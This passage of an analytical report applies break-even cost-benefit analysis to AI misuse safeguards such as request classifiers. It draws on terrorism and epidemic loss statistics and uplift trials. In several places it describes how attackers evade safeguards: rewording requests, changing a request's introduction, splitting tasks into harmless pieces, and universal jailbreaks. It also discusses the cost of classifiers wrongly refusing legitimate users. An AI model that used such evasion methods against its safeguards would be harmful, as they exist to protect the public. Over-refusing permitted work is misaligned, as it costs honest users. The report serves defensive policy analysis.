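The benefit is $40 million, and the fixed and computing costs total $10 million, so the classifier breaks even if users lose $30 million from wrongly blocked requests. At $2 per blocked request, that is 15 million of the 10 billion requests, or 0.15%, three times the assumed rate. If R were only 0.05, the benefit would be $10 million, and the classifier would break even only if it never blocked a legitimate request.

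A safeguard can pass this test at a setting that is much too strict. Suppose the developer widens the classifier's margin, so that b rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the false refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.15%. The benefit rises from $40 million to $45 million and the cost from $20 million to $40 million. The stricter classifier still breaks even, but the change adds $20 million in costs to users and only $5 million in benefits. To choose a setting, a developer has to compare the extra cost with the extra benefit of each increase in strictness.

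All of these answers depend on L or on the loss per attack. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests one way to estimate these values. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. These prices would be based on scenarios, like the estimates behind the border-document rule, and would have the same weaknesses.

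### Base rates

Harmful requests may be far rarer than one in 2,000, in which case a classifier with a false refusal rate of 0.05% will block many more legitimate requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10 million is harmful, a model that receives 10 billion requests a year gets 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier that detects 95% of them catches 950 but also blocks about 5 million legitimate requests, or about 5,300 for every harmful request it catches.

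This ratio does not show that the classifier costs more than it is worth. At $20 million a year for 950 catches, each catch costs about $21,000. The classifier breaks even if one catch in 95,000, or about one a century, prevents a $2 billion attack. Whether that is plausible depends on who makes the harmful requests. If nearly all come from curious people who would never attack anyone, the catches may prevent very little.

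The ratio matters more for what a developer does after a block. A user whose request triggers this classifier has a more than 99.9% chance of being innocent, so a developer that banned users or reported them to the police after one block would almost always punish the wrong person. Reviewing every blocked request for five minutes would take about 200 full-time staff.

Waiting for repeated blocks helps less than it would if the classifier's errors were independent. A virologist who triggers the classifier on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday, because the work is the same. With independent errors, requiring two blocks out of two requests would cut the ratio from 5,300 innocent users per attacker to about three.

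Detecting 95% of harmful requests also differs from stopping 95% of attempts. An attacker who needs one answer and tries ten rewordings has a 40% chance of getting at least one through, if the classifier's chances of catching each one are independent. Someone who needs 20 different answers and risks a ban at every block is much less likely to succeed. In the formula, b refers to attempts, so an analyst needs to know how many answers an attack requires and how many tries an attacker gets.

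### Weighing requests in cybersecurity

A developer can reduce false refusals by setting different rules for different kinds of request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for computer security, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI security company Irregular, found that three leading models refused a request to collect passwords from cloud storage and delete the logs, but complied when only the introduction changed. They therefore recommend judging a request by its technical content and ignoring the user's stated purpose.

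Security experts wrote a set of harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rated them on candidate scales. The team then looked for similar requests that seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the scales until they separated such pairs. This left five:

- Offensive action contribution: how much of an attack the answer would carry out.
- Offensive risk: how much harm the attack could do.
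- Technical complexity: how much expertise the answer contains.
- Defensive benefit: how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- Expected frequency for legitimate users: how often honest people ask for it.

Scanning a private codebase for unused imports contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing code to exploit those vulnerabilities contributes meaningfully, and finding vulnerable targets online and running the code against them is nearly a full attack.

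These scales correspond to parts of the break-even condition. Contribution, complexity and risk together indicate how much harm an answer could add, and the defensive benefit and expected frequency indicate what honest users would lose from a refusal. If h is the expected harm from answering a harmful request, after allowing for displacement, refusing a whole category of requests is worthwhile when

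harmful requests / legitimate requests > v / h

If a refusal costs an honest user $5 and an answer to an attacker adds $50,000 of expected harm, refusing is worth the cost when there is more than one harmful request for every 10,000 legitimate ones.

In their framework, Linder and colleagues deliberately rate the harm a single answer could do and leave out how often attackers would ask, arguing that a few capable attackers cause most of the damage in cybersecurity. That is a good reason to examine individual answers closely, but without the number of harmful requests, the ratings alone cannot settle whether a refusal breaks even. Treating a request as a sign of malice because legitimate users rarely make it has a similar problem, since attackers can make the same request even less often. This may be true of some requests made during an emergency response to a break-in.

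An attacker can also divide a task into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the GTG-1002 attack, and recommend additional controls that examine a user's requests together. False refusals matter especially in security, because one that leaves a hospital's network unrepaired increases the loss from attacks as well as wasting an employee's time. An analyst should count that extra loss either in v or as a reduction in R, but not both.

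### From evasion effort to risk

To estimate b, a developer needs to convert test results into attacks prevented. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one covers novices, defined as people who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

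Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need. Red-teamers try to get the model to fulfil them, and the developer records how many it fulfils and how long this takes. Because banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, the developer tells them when a ban would have happened and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

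The experts also estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), how likely an attempt is to succeed after t days of work, p(t), and how the time that attackers are willing to invest is distributed, w(t). The expected yearly loss is

a × D × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers. Safeguards lower it by using up the attackers' time. If r is the number of requests a novice has had answered, Q the number they make per day on an unguarded model, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for those requests, then

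p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer.

Suppose each day of useful work requires two more days of evading safeguards. Someone willing to spend 90 days then gets only 30 days of useful work. The table shows how this could affect a hypothetical group of attackers.

| Time an attacker will invest | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Success with an unguarded model | Success with a guarded model |
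|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 360 days | 10% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.8% |

With five attempts a year and $1 billion in damage per success, the expected loss is $30 million without AI, $140 million with the unguarded model and $40 million with the guarded one. Clymer and colleagues focus on the remaining uplift, the $10 million that the guarded model adds to the loss without AI, and compare it with a limit set in advance. Break-even analysis instead uses the $100 million that the safeguard saves, which is 71% of the loss with the unguarded model. Setting b to 0.71 and both g and d to 0.5 gives an R of about 0.18.

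The calculation has no term for attackers who stop using the guarded model. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests in the same order and only take longer over them. If evasion took nine days for each day of useful work, the formula would give someone with 90 days only nine days' progress, less than they could make without AI. A real attacker would abandon the guarded model. An analyst should therefore set the chance of success no lower than what the attacker could achieve without AI or with the best unguarded model available. If that unguarded model is good enough, most of the $100 million saving disappears.

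The method is also a poor fit for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this, and call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They make the safety case cautious by choosing assumptions that overstate the remaining risk, but those assumptions can bias a break-even analysis in either direction. Using unusually skilled red-teamers makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, while assuming too many attempts or too much damage per success makes it look more valuable.

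The model helps to value the repairs that follow red-teaming. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly any request. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to make progress. They assume that the developer can respond within one month. In the hypothetical case above, a permanent universal jailbreak would eventually raise the loss from $40 million to $140 million a year, or by about $8 million a month. A reward programme that led to a repair four months earlier could save up to $33 million, though less if the attackers were only starting out.

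### Adding a second safeguard

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case combines refusal training, identity checks, classifiers on requests and answers, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and daily repairs. Each added safeguard has to justify its cost by reducing the loss that remains with the others in place.

Suppose a developer already has the $20 million classifier, which saves $40 million of a $200 million baseline loss, and considers adding a second one with the same cost and blocking rate. If their errors are independent, the second stops 80% of the attempts that get past the first. Together they stop 96%, which raises R from 0.20 to 0.24, so the second classifier saves only another $8 million.

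Together, the two classifiers pass the break-even test, with $48 million in benefits against $40 million in costs. But society's net gain is $20 million a year with one classifier and only $8 million with both. If the same jailbreaks tend to defeat both, the second is worth even less.

Some safeguards make each other more effective. An identity check can stop a banned user from opening a new account in five minutes, but it does little if the developer never bans anyone. If each safeguard alone would stop 10% of attempts but both together would stop 50%, an analyst who tested them separately might reject both. The analyst can avoid this by comparing whole packages, as Stewart and Mueller did for aircraft security, and then checking how costs and benefits change when one measure is removed.

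Clymer and colleagues note that defences outside the model, such as securing critical infrastructure, reduce either the damage from an attack or its chance of success. If such defences halved the baseline loss, the critical risk reduction for every safeguard on the model would double.

### Controls that lose value over time

The values of g and d will change because capabilities that only the most advanced models have today become cheaper to reproduce. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models this for controls meant to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from certain actors. Each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth acquiring, and the authorities have more actors to monitor. The controls fail when enforcement requires more than the authorities can sustain.

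An example shows why controls delay misuse. Suppose 100 groups would each gain $10 million from a capability that costs $6 million to acquire. A control that doubles the cost to $12 million deters all of them. If hardware and algorithms improve until the uncontrolled cost is $3 million, the control raises it only to $6 million, and the capability is worth acquiring again for all 100 groups. The control delays them for as long as the cost takes to fall. It makes no difference to groups that would pay $50 million, or to those that would not pay even $3 million.

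For a safeguard on one model, the spread of alternatives reduces g and increases d. Suppose the hypothetical classifier's $40 million yearly saving halves every year while its cost stays at $20 million. The classifier saves more than it costs in the first year, breaks even in the second and loses money in the third. Blocked users would also have better alternatives by then, so v would fall and reduce the loss. If the guarded model has no good substitute, v might be $5 and d only 0.1, which gives a cost of $35 million and a benefit of $72 million. If it has close substitutes, v might be $0.50 and d 0.8, which gives a cost of $12.5 million and a benefit of $16 million. The benefit exceeds the cost in both cases, but the net benefit drops from $37 million to $3.5 million.

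L may rise meanwhile, since cheaper capabilities allow more people to attempt an attack. This does not necessarily make the safeguard break even, because many of these additional people will now be able to use an unguarded alternative.

Sytsma concludes that governments should use the time to develop defences and to control the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, which may stay scarce for longer. He also recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors increases. The cost of automated classifiers grows more slowly than that of human review.

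How attackers respond to cost is the least certain part of the argument. Firms, states and criminals may compare prices with expected gains, but someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not. Michael Kenney's evidence of poorly skilled militants also suggests that some attackers would fail to find an alternative even if it were cheap. Against such attackers, a control might stay valuable for much longer than the price of the capability would suggest.

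### Break-even analysis for AI research

RAND has also applied the method to research funding. Its *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment* (2026) examined whether a large national programme of research on trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary on Society Speaks' public polling page, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026).

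The break-even condition for a safeguard needs two additions when applied to research, because research may fail and may make AI more useful as well as less dangerous. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and addresses $20 billion in yearly losses. If success were certain, it would have to remove 5% of the losses to break even. With a 20% chance of success, it would have to remove 25% when it succeeded. If success also added $2 billion a year to the benefits of AI, the required reduction would fall to 15%. The chance of success is the hardest of these inputs to defend, because nobody can test a research programme before funding it.

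The size of the incidents matters as much as it did for counterterrorism. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) recounts an October 2025 report that set out scenarios with losses from millions of dollars to billions or more. RAND describes the report as exploring what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. To break even, a programme costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent 100 incidents a year if each cost $10 million, or one every ten years if each cost $10 billion. Jackson argues that countries should judge AI by the benefits that remain after paying for such incidents.

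The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* by considering threats to human survival. In most of the cases he examines, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. One reason is that, at a value of $14.2 million per statistical life, eliminating a 1% chance of dying is worth $142,000 to each person, or $7,100 a year for 20 years. But the result depends on how well the spending works, which a break-even analysis would leave open. A loss estimate that includes human extinction is also of little use for valuing a classifier aimed at much smaller attacks.

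An analyst with a good estimate of L still cannot assume that R stays the same when L changes. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable AI. Moving some of the customers' share to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in a dangerous world, and from 25% to 14% in a safer one. With the same limit on what customers give up, the relative risk reduction is 32% in the dangerous world and 44% in the safer one. An analyst who applied the 44% to the dangerous world would overstate the benefit by more than a third.

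## Loss statistics: harms dominated by rare, very large events

Averaging the losses from past events gives a poor estimate of the baseline loss, L, for terrorism and disease. Their losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. The average will be far too low if the record contains none of these events, and may be far too high if a short record contains one. Averaging works for car accidents because next year's deaths will be close to this year's.

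### Power laws and caps

Statisticians often describe fat-tailed losses with a power law. If m is the smallest event in the data, the chance that an event is at least as large as x is

P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. At an exponent of 1.4, an event ten times as large is 25 times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size adds 40% as much to the average loss as the one before, so the average is finite. At an exponent of 0.7, an event ten times as large is only five times as rare. Each tenfold increase then adds twice as much as the one before, so the average keeps growing as larger events become possible. At any exponent of 1 or below, the average is infinite unless losses have a cap.

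Real losses do have a cap, since no attack can kill more people than there are. If events larger than H cannot happen, the average for any exponent other than 1 is

mean = m × α / (1 − α) × [(H/m)^(1−α) − 1] / [1 − (m/H)^α]

Suppose the smallest event kills 10 people. At an exponent of 1.4, the average is about 35 deaths whether deaths per event are capped at 10 million or 1 billion. At 0.7, raising the cap from 10 million to 1 billion increases the average fourfold, from about 1,450 deaths to about 5,840.

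Past averages are misleading in the second case because the largest events are usually missing from the record. At an exponent of 0.7 and a cap of 1 billion, only one event in about 3,200 kills more than a million people, but these events account for 88% of the average. A record of 100 events has a 97% chance of containing none of them. Such records would average about 715 deaths per event, an eighth of the true average.

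### Large terrorist attacks

The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next deadliest attack in a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) used this database to examine whether the attack was a freak event or was reasonably likely given the record of smaller attacks.

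Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack from the data and fitted a power law to the attacks that killed at least ten people. The tail exponent, which describes the chance of an attack of at least a given size, was 1.4. (They report 2.4, the exponent for an attack of exactly a given size, which is always one higher.) They drew 10,000 random samples from the record, refitted the curve to each, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as New York's during the forty years. The average was 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 41%. When they also let the procedure choose where the tail began, the estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18% to 67%.

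Other curves fitted the data about as well. A log-normal, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, gave a chance of 11%, and a third type of curve gave 19%. The full range of 11% to 35% corresponds to one such attack somewhere in the world every 90 to 340 years, so the estimated frequency of the most important event varies almost fourfold among curves that fit about equally well.

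The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 varied even more, because they also depended on how many deadly attacks of any size there would be. The chance of another attack on that scale was 4% to 12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, and 19% to 46% with 2,000 a year, roughly the level of 2007.

How much the cap affects the average also depends on which attacks the analyst includes. International attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, make up 12% of the database and have a tail exponent of 0.93. The cap changes the average for these attacks alone but hardly affects the average for all attacks. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size. If AI made biological attacks more common, the overall tail would become fatter, and the historical record would understate L.

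The journal published several replies. In an *Editorial* introducing them, Paddock (2013) reports that participants questioned how to model extreme events and whether terrorist attacks are independent draws from a single distribution. In one reply, Mohler (2014) cites research on "self-exciting" models, in which one attack makes others more likely for a time. Another reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), expresses doubt about the value of large-scale historical trends for predicting rare events. For a break-even analysis, a change in what attackers can do is a more serious problem than clustering, because it alters the long-run average, while clustering mostly affects when attacks happen. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that their assumption of a stable process is unlikely to hold in the long term.

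They also point out that the record contains only attacks that got past the security of the time, which makes it a poor baseline for judging that security. It is a better baseline for judging a new AI safeguard, because the police and intelligence services will be there with or without the safeguard.

### Epidemics

Epidemics have a fatter tail than terrorist attacks. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median epidemic killed 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. Using only the largest third, which killed more than about 200,000 people each, they estimated a tail exponent of about 0.6.

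Taken literally, this exponent implies an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb avoid this by capping an epidemic's deaths at the world's population, 7.7 billion in 2020. They stretch the scale of the data so that the cap moves to infinity, fit the power law to the stretched data, and convert the result back. Epidemics above the threshold then have an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical data, and the average for all epidemics rises from 4.9 million to about 7 million.

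Death tolls from ancient plagues are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of the data, randomly changing each toll by up to 20%. The exponent stayed below 1. The small number of large epidemics creates more uncertainty. Their standard error allows exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7, and an exponent above 1 would mean a finite average even without a cap on deaths.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, fit them equally well. The log-normal was not significantly better than the power law for the 21 largest epidemics, but it was when Corral included smaller ones. The power law's fitted exponent also kept rising as Corral raised the threshold for a large epidemic, which happens when one fits a power law to log-normal data.

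This is a good reason to distrust the exponent of 0.6, but it does not make the historical average safer to use. With Corral's reported parameters, the log-normal has an average of about 25 million deaths, and more than half of that comes from impossible epidemics that kill over 7.7 billion people. Excluding those leaves an average of about 11 million, still higher than Cirillo and Taleb's figure. Under both curves, the historical average is lower than the expected loss.

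Adjusting for population growth makes a larger difference. The Antonine plague of 165 to 180 killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7% of everyone alive. The same share of today's population would be 283 million. Cirillo and Taleb find a fat tail with or without this adjustment, but an analyst who needs a number for L has to decide whether a modern epidemic would kill a similar number of people or a similar share. There is reason to expect a smaller share because of modern medicine, or a larger one if someone designed the pathogen to kill.

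### The loss from one pandemic or cyberattack

Multiplying Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million deaths by the official US value of $14.2 million per statistical life gives a loss of $99 trillion. This overstates what the world would pay to prevent these deaths, because the US value is based on the choices of people in a rich country. If 4% of the dead were Americans, the loss in the United States alone would be about $4 trillion, excluding economic disruption.

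Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), puts the mortality risk that the United States faced from Covid-19 at roughly 0.3%. In a population of 340 million, that is about a million deaths, or $10 trillion at the $10 million per life that Jones uses. He estimates that the country gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce the risk.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, express losses as a share of consumption, the goods and services that people use. They assume that a "mega-virus" arrives once every 50 years on average and permanently reduces consumption by an average of 17%. The 17% includes the value of lives lost. They treat the death of 1% of the population as equivalent to losing at least 5% of consumption, so a 17% loss corresponds to the deaths of about 3% of the population. For bioterrorism, they assume an attack every 25 years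 with an average loss of 3%. They warn that such figures are subjective and perhaps speculative, unlike their figures for floods and storms, which draw on a good deal of data.

A large cyberattack mostly costs money, so an analyst can estimate the loss from the number of organisations affected, the length of the disruption and the cost per day. If an attack on widely used software stopped a million firms for three days, and each firm lost $10,000 a day, the loss would be $30 billion. If the same attack reached only 1,000 firms, the loss would be $30 million. The number of firms that use the software limits the loss, although deaths in hospitals or power failures could push it above that limit. Cirillo and Taleb note that operational losses, which include firms' losses from fraud and failed systems, are one of the few things they know of that vary as wildly as pandemic deaths.

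### The dismal theorem

Cirillo and Taleb's correction works because they know the cap on losses. Weitzman (2008) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that for some catastrophes nobody knows enough to set a cap, and that the usual cost-benefit comparison can then break down. He called this result the dismal theorem.

People have only a finite number of observations for estimating how much outcomes vary, so they can never quite rule out that the true variation is much greater than it has looked so far. Allowing for this possibility gives the forecast a power-law tail, even if the outcomes follow a bell curve.

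The argument also depends on an extra dollar being worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In the standard economic formulas, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman showed that this value rises faster than the probability of disaster falls, so the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything to secure it.

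Weitzman did not recommend this. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends, and derived it from how much people would pay to avoid that end. The result is then finite, but it depends on the figure for that payment. In his example, civilisation has a 0.5% chance of ending. If its survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. If it is worth 100 times, the same formula gives 33%, and nobody has a good way to choose between the two valuations.

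With a thin tail, an analyst can ignore the most extreme outcomes and still get nearly the right answer. Weitzman argued that an analyst can't count on this with a fat tail unless there is good independent reason to believe that losses are limited. Losses from a cyberattack on one company are limited because the company can lose only what it has, but the limit is much less clear for an engineered pandemic. Weitzman included pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" among the other catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, though he thought climate change was more worrying.

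Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. His example is a rule on how far from a geological fault people may build. A planner first considers only earthquakes that happen at least once a century and settles on 100 metres. The planner then adds progressively rarer earthquakes, such as the thousand-year and ten-thousand-year ones. If the distance soon stops changing, the tail matters but the planner can still find a good rule. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, no best rule exists, and the dismal theorem concerns only this case.

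In a simplified model, Nordhaus showed that a fat tail alone does not make the expected value infinite. Risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar gains value as people become poorer, must also be at least one plus the tail exponent. Weitzman used a risk aversion of 2, so the exponent would have to be 1 or below. Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and estimated exponents of about 4 for all large falls and 2.4 for the very largest. He concluded that economic disasters are common but not fat-tailed enough for Weitzman's theorem to apply.

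This evidence is more convincing for wars and recessions than for a global pandemic. Every country in the sample could trade with others or receive aid from them, so the data cannot show how bad a disaster would be if it struck everywhere at once.

Nordhaus also objected that the standard formula implies absurd choices. Under that formula, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit. In practice, people accept a tiny risk of ruin when removing the risk is very expensive.

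His most useful point for evaluating a safeguard is that Weitzman's model contains no policies. The loss from asteroids might be unlimited, but if nothing could stop the largest ones, they should not affect how much to spend. Similarly, if the people capable of the worst attacks would succeed without the guarded model, those attacks greatly increase L but do not increase the benefit of a classifier.

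### Spending on several catastrophes

Jones avoids infinite losses by fixing the size of the catastrophe and calculating what it is worth to remove a 1% chance of death. At $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $5,000 per person a year for two decades, or about 5% of GDP. Jones includes bad actors as a source of the risk, and gives the example of someone using AI to design a lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the interests of distant generations.

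The 5% is the value of removing the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of it, no more than 0.5% of GDP would be justified. For a single safeguard, however, the calculation sets hardly any limit. At $5,000 per person, removing the whole risk would be worth $1.7 trillion a year in a country of 340 million people, so a $20 million classifier would break even if it removed one part in 85,000 of the risk. Almost any safeguard could reduce the risk by that much, but nobody could measure whether it had.

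Society also faces other catastrophes, and Martin and Pindyck show why it cannot evaluate them one at a time. Suppose two disasters are certain to happen and each would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent one but only 60% to prevent both, because the first sacrifice leaves them poorer and makes any further sacrifice hurt more. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but society does best by preventing only one.

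Martin and Pindyck then apply this reasoning to seven catastrophes, using their rough estimates of frequency, damage and cost. At a risk aversion of 2, society should prevent five of them, including the mega-virus and bioterrorism, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. At a risk aversion of 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, even though the benefit of preventing bioterrorism would still exceed the cost if it were the only catastrophe prevented.

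None of this affects a $20 million classifier, which is far too small to make society noticeably poorer. Martin and Pindyck agree that the ordinary test works for projects that are small relative to the economy, as long as there are not too many of them. Their argument does apply to spending on the scale of Jones's 5% of GDP, which would compete for money with similarly large spending on pandemics, nuclear terrorism and climate change.

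For measures that reduce more than one risk, they recommend treating the related risks as a single catastrophe. For example, an identity check that deters both biological and computer attacks should be judged against the combined loss. Comparing its full cost with each loss separately would make it look too expensive in both cases.

### Overreaction and worst cases

Some of the loss from a catastrophe depends on how people respond to it. In *The curse of the Black Swan*, Mueller and Stewart (2016) argue that shocking events do most of their lasting damage through the reactions they provoke. In 1985, a bomb on an Air India flight from Canada killed 329 people, 280 of them Canadians. Relative to population, Canada lost about as many people as the United States did in the September 11 attacks. Canada tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, while the United States went to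 war in Afghanistan.

An analyst should include the likely reaction to an attack in L, since a safeguard that prevents the attack also prevents the reaction. But it is better to show the loss from the reaction separately, because a government could avoid much of it by responding more calmly.

Mueller and Stewart also argue that people tend to treat an exceptional event as a sign of many more to come. After 9/11, US intelligence agencies expected a second wave of even worse attacks, but hardly any terrorist attack before or since has done a tenth as much damage. This is compatible with Clauset and Woodard's finding that 9/11 was not a statistical outlier, because an event can be consistent with the historical record and still be very rare. Attacks this large happen once every 90 to 340 years worldwide, so one does not imply that more will soon follow.

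Mueller and Stewart add that once people have accepted an expensive response, it is hard to reverse because any cut seems to make them less safe. A developer that introduced a broad block after an AI-assisted attack could have the same difficulty removing it.

A different approach to catastrophes is the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, without estimating probabilities. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to leave people worse off. The rule depends only on the worst case, so it could justify an enormous cost to avoid a disaster that will almost certainly never happen.

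Sunstein nevertheless finds the rule attractive when the worst case is very bad and not especially improbable, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support preventing it anyway. In *Laws of Fear*, he also defends the rule for potential catastrophes to which science cannot assign a probability, which comes closer to describing an AI-assisted pandemic. Even then, the rule does not automatically favour a safeguard, because in its own worst case the safeguard could block research that would have stopped a natural pandemic.

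### Reporting a break-even result with a fat tail

In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) advises against basing decisions about pandemics on the expected average without a real reason to think a particular case is different. This is a serious objection to dividing a safeguard's cost by a single value of L. An analyst can answer much of this objection by showing how the result changes with assumptions about the tail.

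The cap needs to appear next to the result. The table shows the critical risk reduction for the hypothetical classifier that costs $20 million a year, if an AI-assisted attack killing at least ten people would happen once every ten years without it. The table counts only deaths, at $14.2 million each.

| Largest possible attack | Critical risk reduction, exponent 1.4 | Critical risk reduction, exponent 0.7 |
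|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | 48% | 19% |
| 1 million deaths | 41% | 2% |
| 10 million deaths | 40% | 1% |
| 1 billion deaths | 40% | 0.24% |

If the classifier removes 20% of the risk, it fails at an exponent of 1.4 whatever the cap. At 0.7, it barely passes with the lowest cap and passes easily with the others. An analyst would therefore reject the classifier using Clauset and Woodard's exponent for all terrorist attacks, but approve it using Cirillo and Taleb's for epidemics. The choice between them depends on whether AI-assisted attacks would resemble bombings or diseases, which depends on the weapons and can't be determined by fitting a distribution to data.

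A break-even curve avoids the need to choose an exponent. It shows how often an attack of each size would have to happen, without the classifier, to justify the cost. With a risk reduction of 20%, some points on the curve are:

| Deaths in the attack | Loss | Classifier breaks even if the attack would happen once every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $142 million | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | $14.2 billion | 142 years |
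| 100,000 | $1.42 trillion | 14,200 years |
| 10 million | $142 trillion | 1.4 million years |

The table resembles Mueller and Stewart's comparison of attacks from Fort Hood to a nuclear bomb, but its sizes rise in regular steps to show the effect of the exponent. Each tenfold increase in size makes the break-even interval ten times as long. If attacks become rare faster than that, as they do at any exponent above 1, the case for the classifier depends mainly on preventing small attacks, and if they become rare more slowly, it depends on preventing the largest ones. Readers who consider the bottom rows too speculative can check whether the upper rows are enough to justify the classifier.

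An analyst should also report how much of the benefit comes from preventing the rarest, largest attacks. At an exponent of 0.7 and a cap of 1 billion deaths, the expected loss is $8.3 billion a year, and the classifier saves $1.7 billion of it. Attacks that kill more than a million people account for 88% of this saving, and attacks that kill more than 1,000 account for 99%. These figures assume that the classifier is equally good at preventing attacks of every size. If it stopped none of the attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, because only experts with other options could carry them out, the saving would fall to just under the classifier's $20 million cost.

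### The tail of blocked research

The losses from a safeguard's false refusals may also be fat-tailed. The estimate of the classifier's cost is based on an assumed average loss of $2 per false refusal. Most false refusals waste a few minutes, but a very small number could delay a vaccine or leave a serious software flaw unrepaired. An average from a survey of users would probably miss the largest losses. Martin and Pindyck allow for this kind of effect by extending their model to "bonanzas", such as research that raises the chance of a very good outcome.

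Cirillo and Taleb's record contains about one epidemic every 34 years, with an average of 7 million deaths each. The expected loss is therefore roughly 206,000 deaths a year, or $2.9 trillion a year at the US value per life. If false refusals slowed medical research enough to make epidemics deadlier by one part in 100,000, the added harm would be $29 million a year, more than the classifier's estimated cost.

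A larger effect would be needed to cancel a benefit that itself comes from the tail. The $1.7 billion saving at an exponent of 0.7 would disappear if blocked research made epidemics about 0.06% deadlier. This is a second break-even point, and biologists who know how much their work depends on the model could judge whether it is plausible. An analyst who leaves it out is comparing pandemics that the classifier might prevent with only the few minutes an average user loses.

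## Controlled trials: how much AI access helps an attacker

Historical loss records describe attackers who worked almost entirely without AI. A misuse safeguard can prevent only the harm that AI access would add, because a blocked attacker still has textbooks, search engines and their own experience. Researchers call the ability that AI access adds "uplift", and they measure it in controlled trials much like those used to test drugs.

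### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with skills similar to those of the attackers they worry about, and randomly assign them to two groups, one with access to AI and the internet and one with access to only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so participants work on a harmless proxy task that needs some of the same skills. In a well-run trial, scorers do not know which participants had AI access, because a scorer who expects AI to help might grade the AI users generously. Participants always know whether they have AI access, which may affect how hard they try.

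The result is usually a ratio. If 10% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeed, the ratio is 2.

In studies published in 2024, RAND and OpenAI compared plans for biological attacks that people wrote with and without AI, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

### Novices in a laboratory

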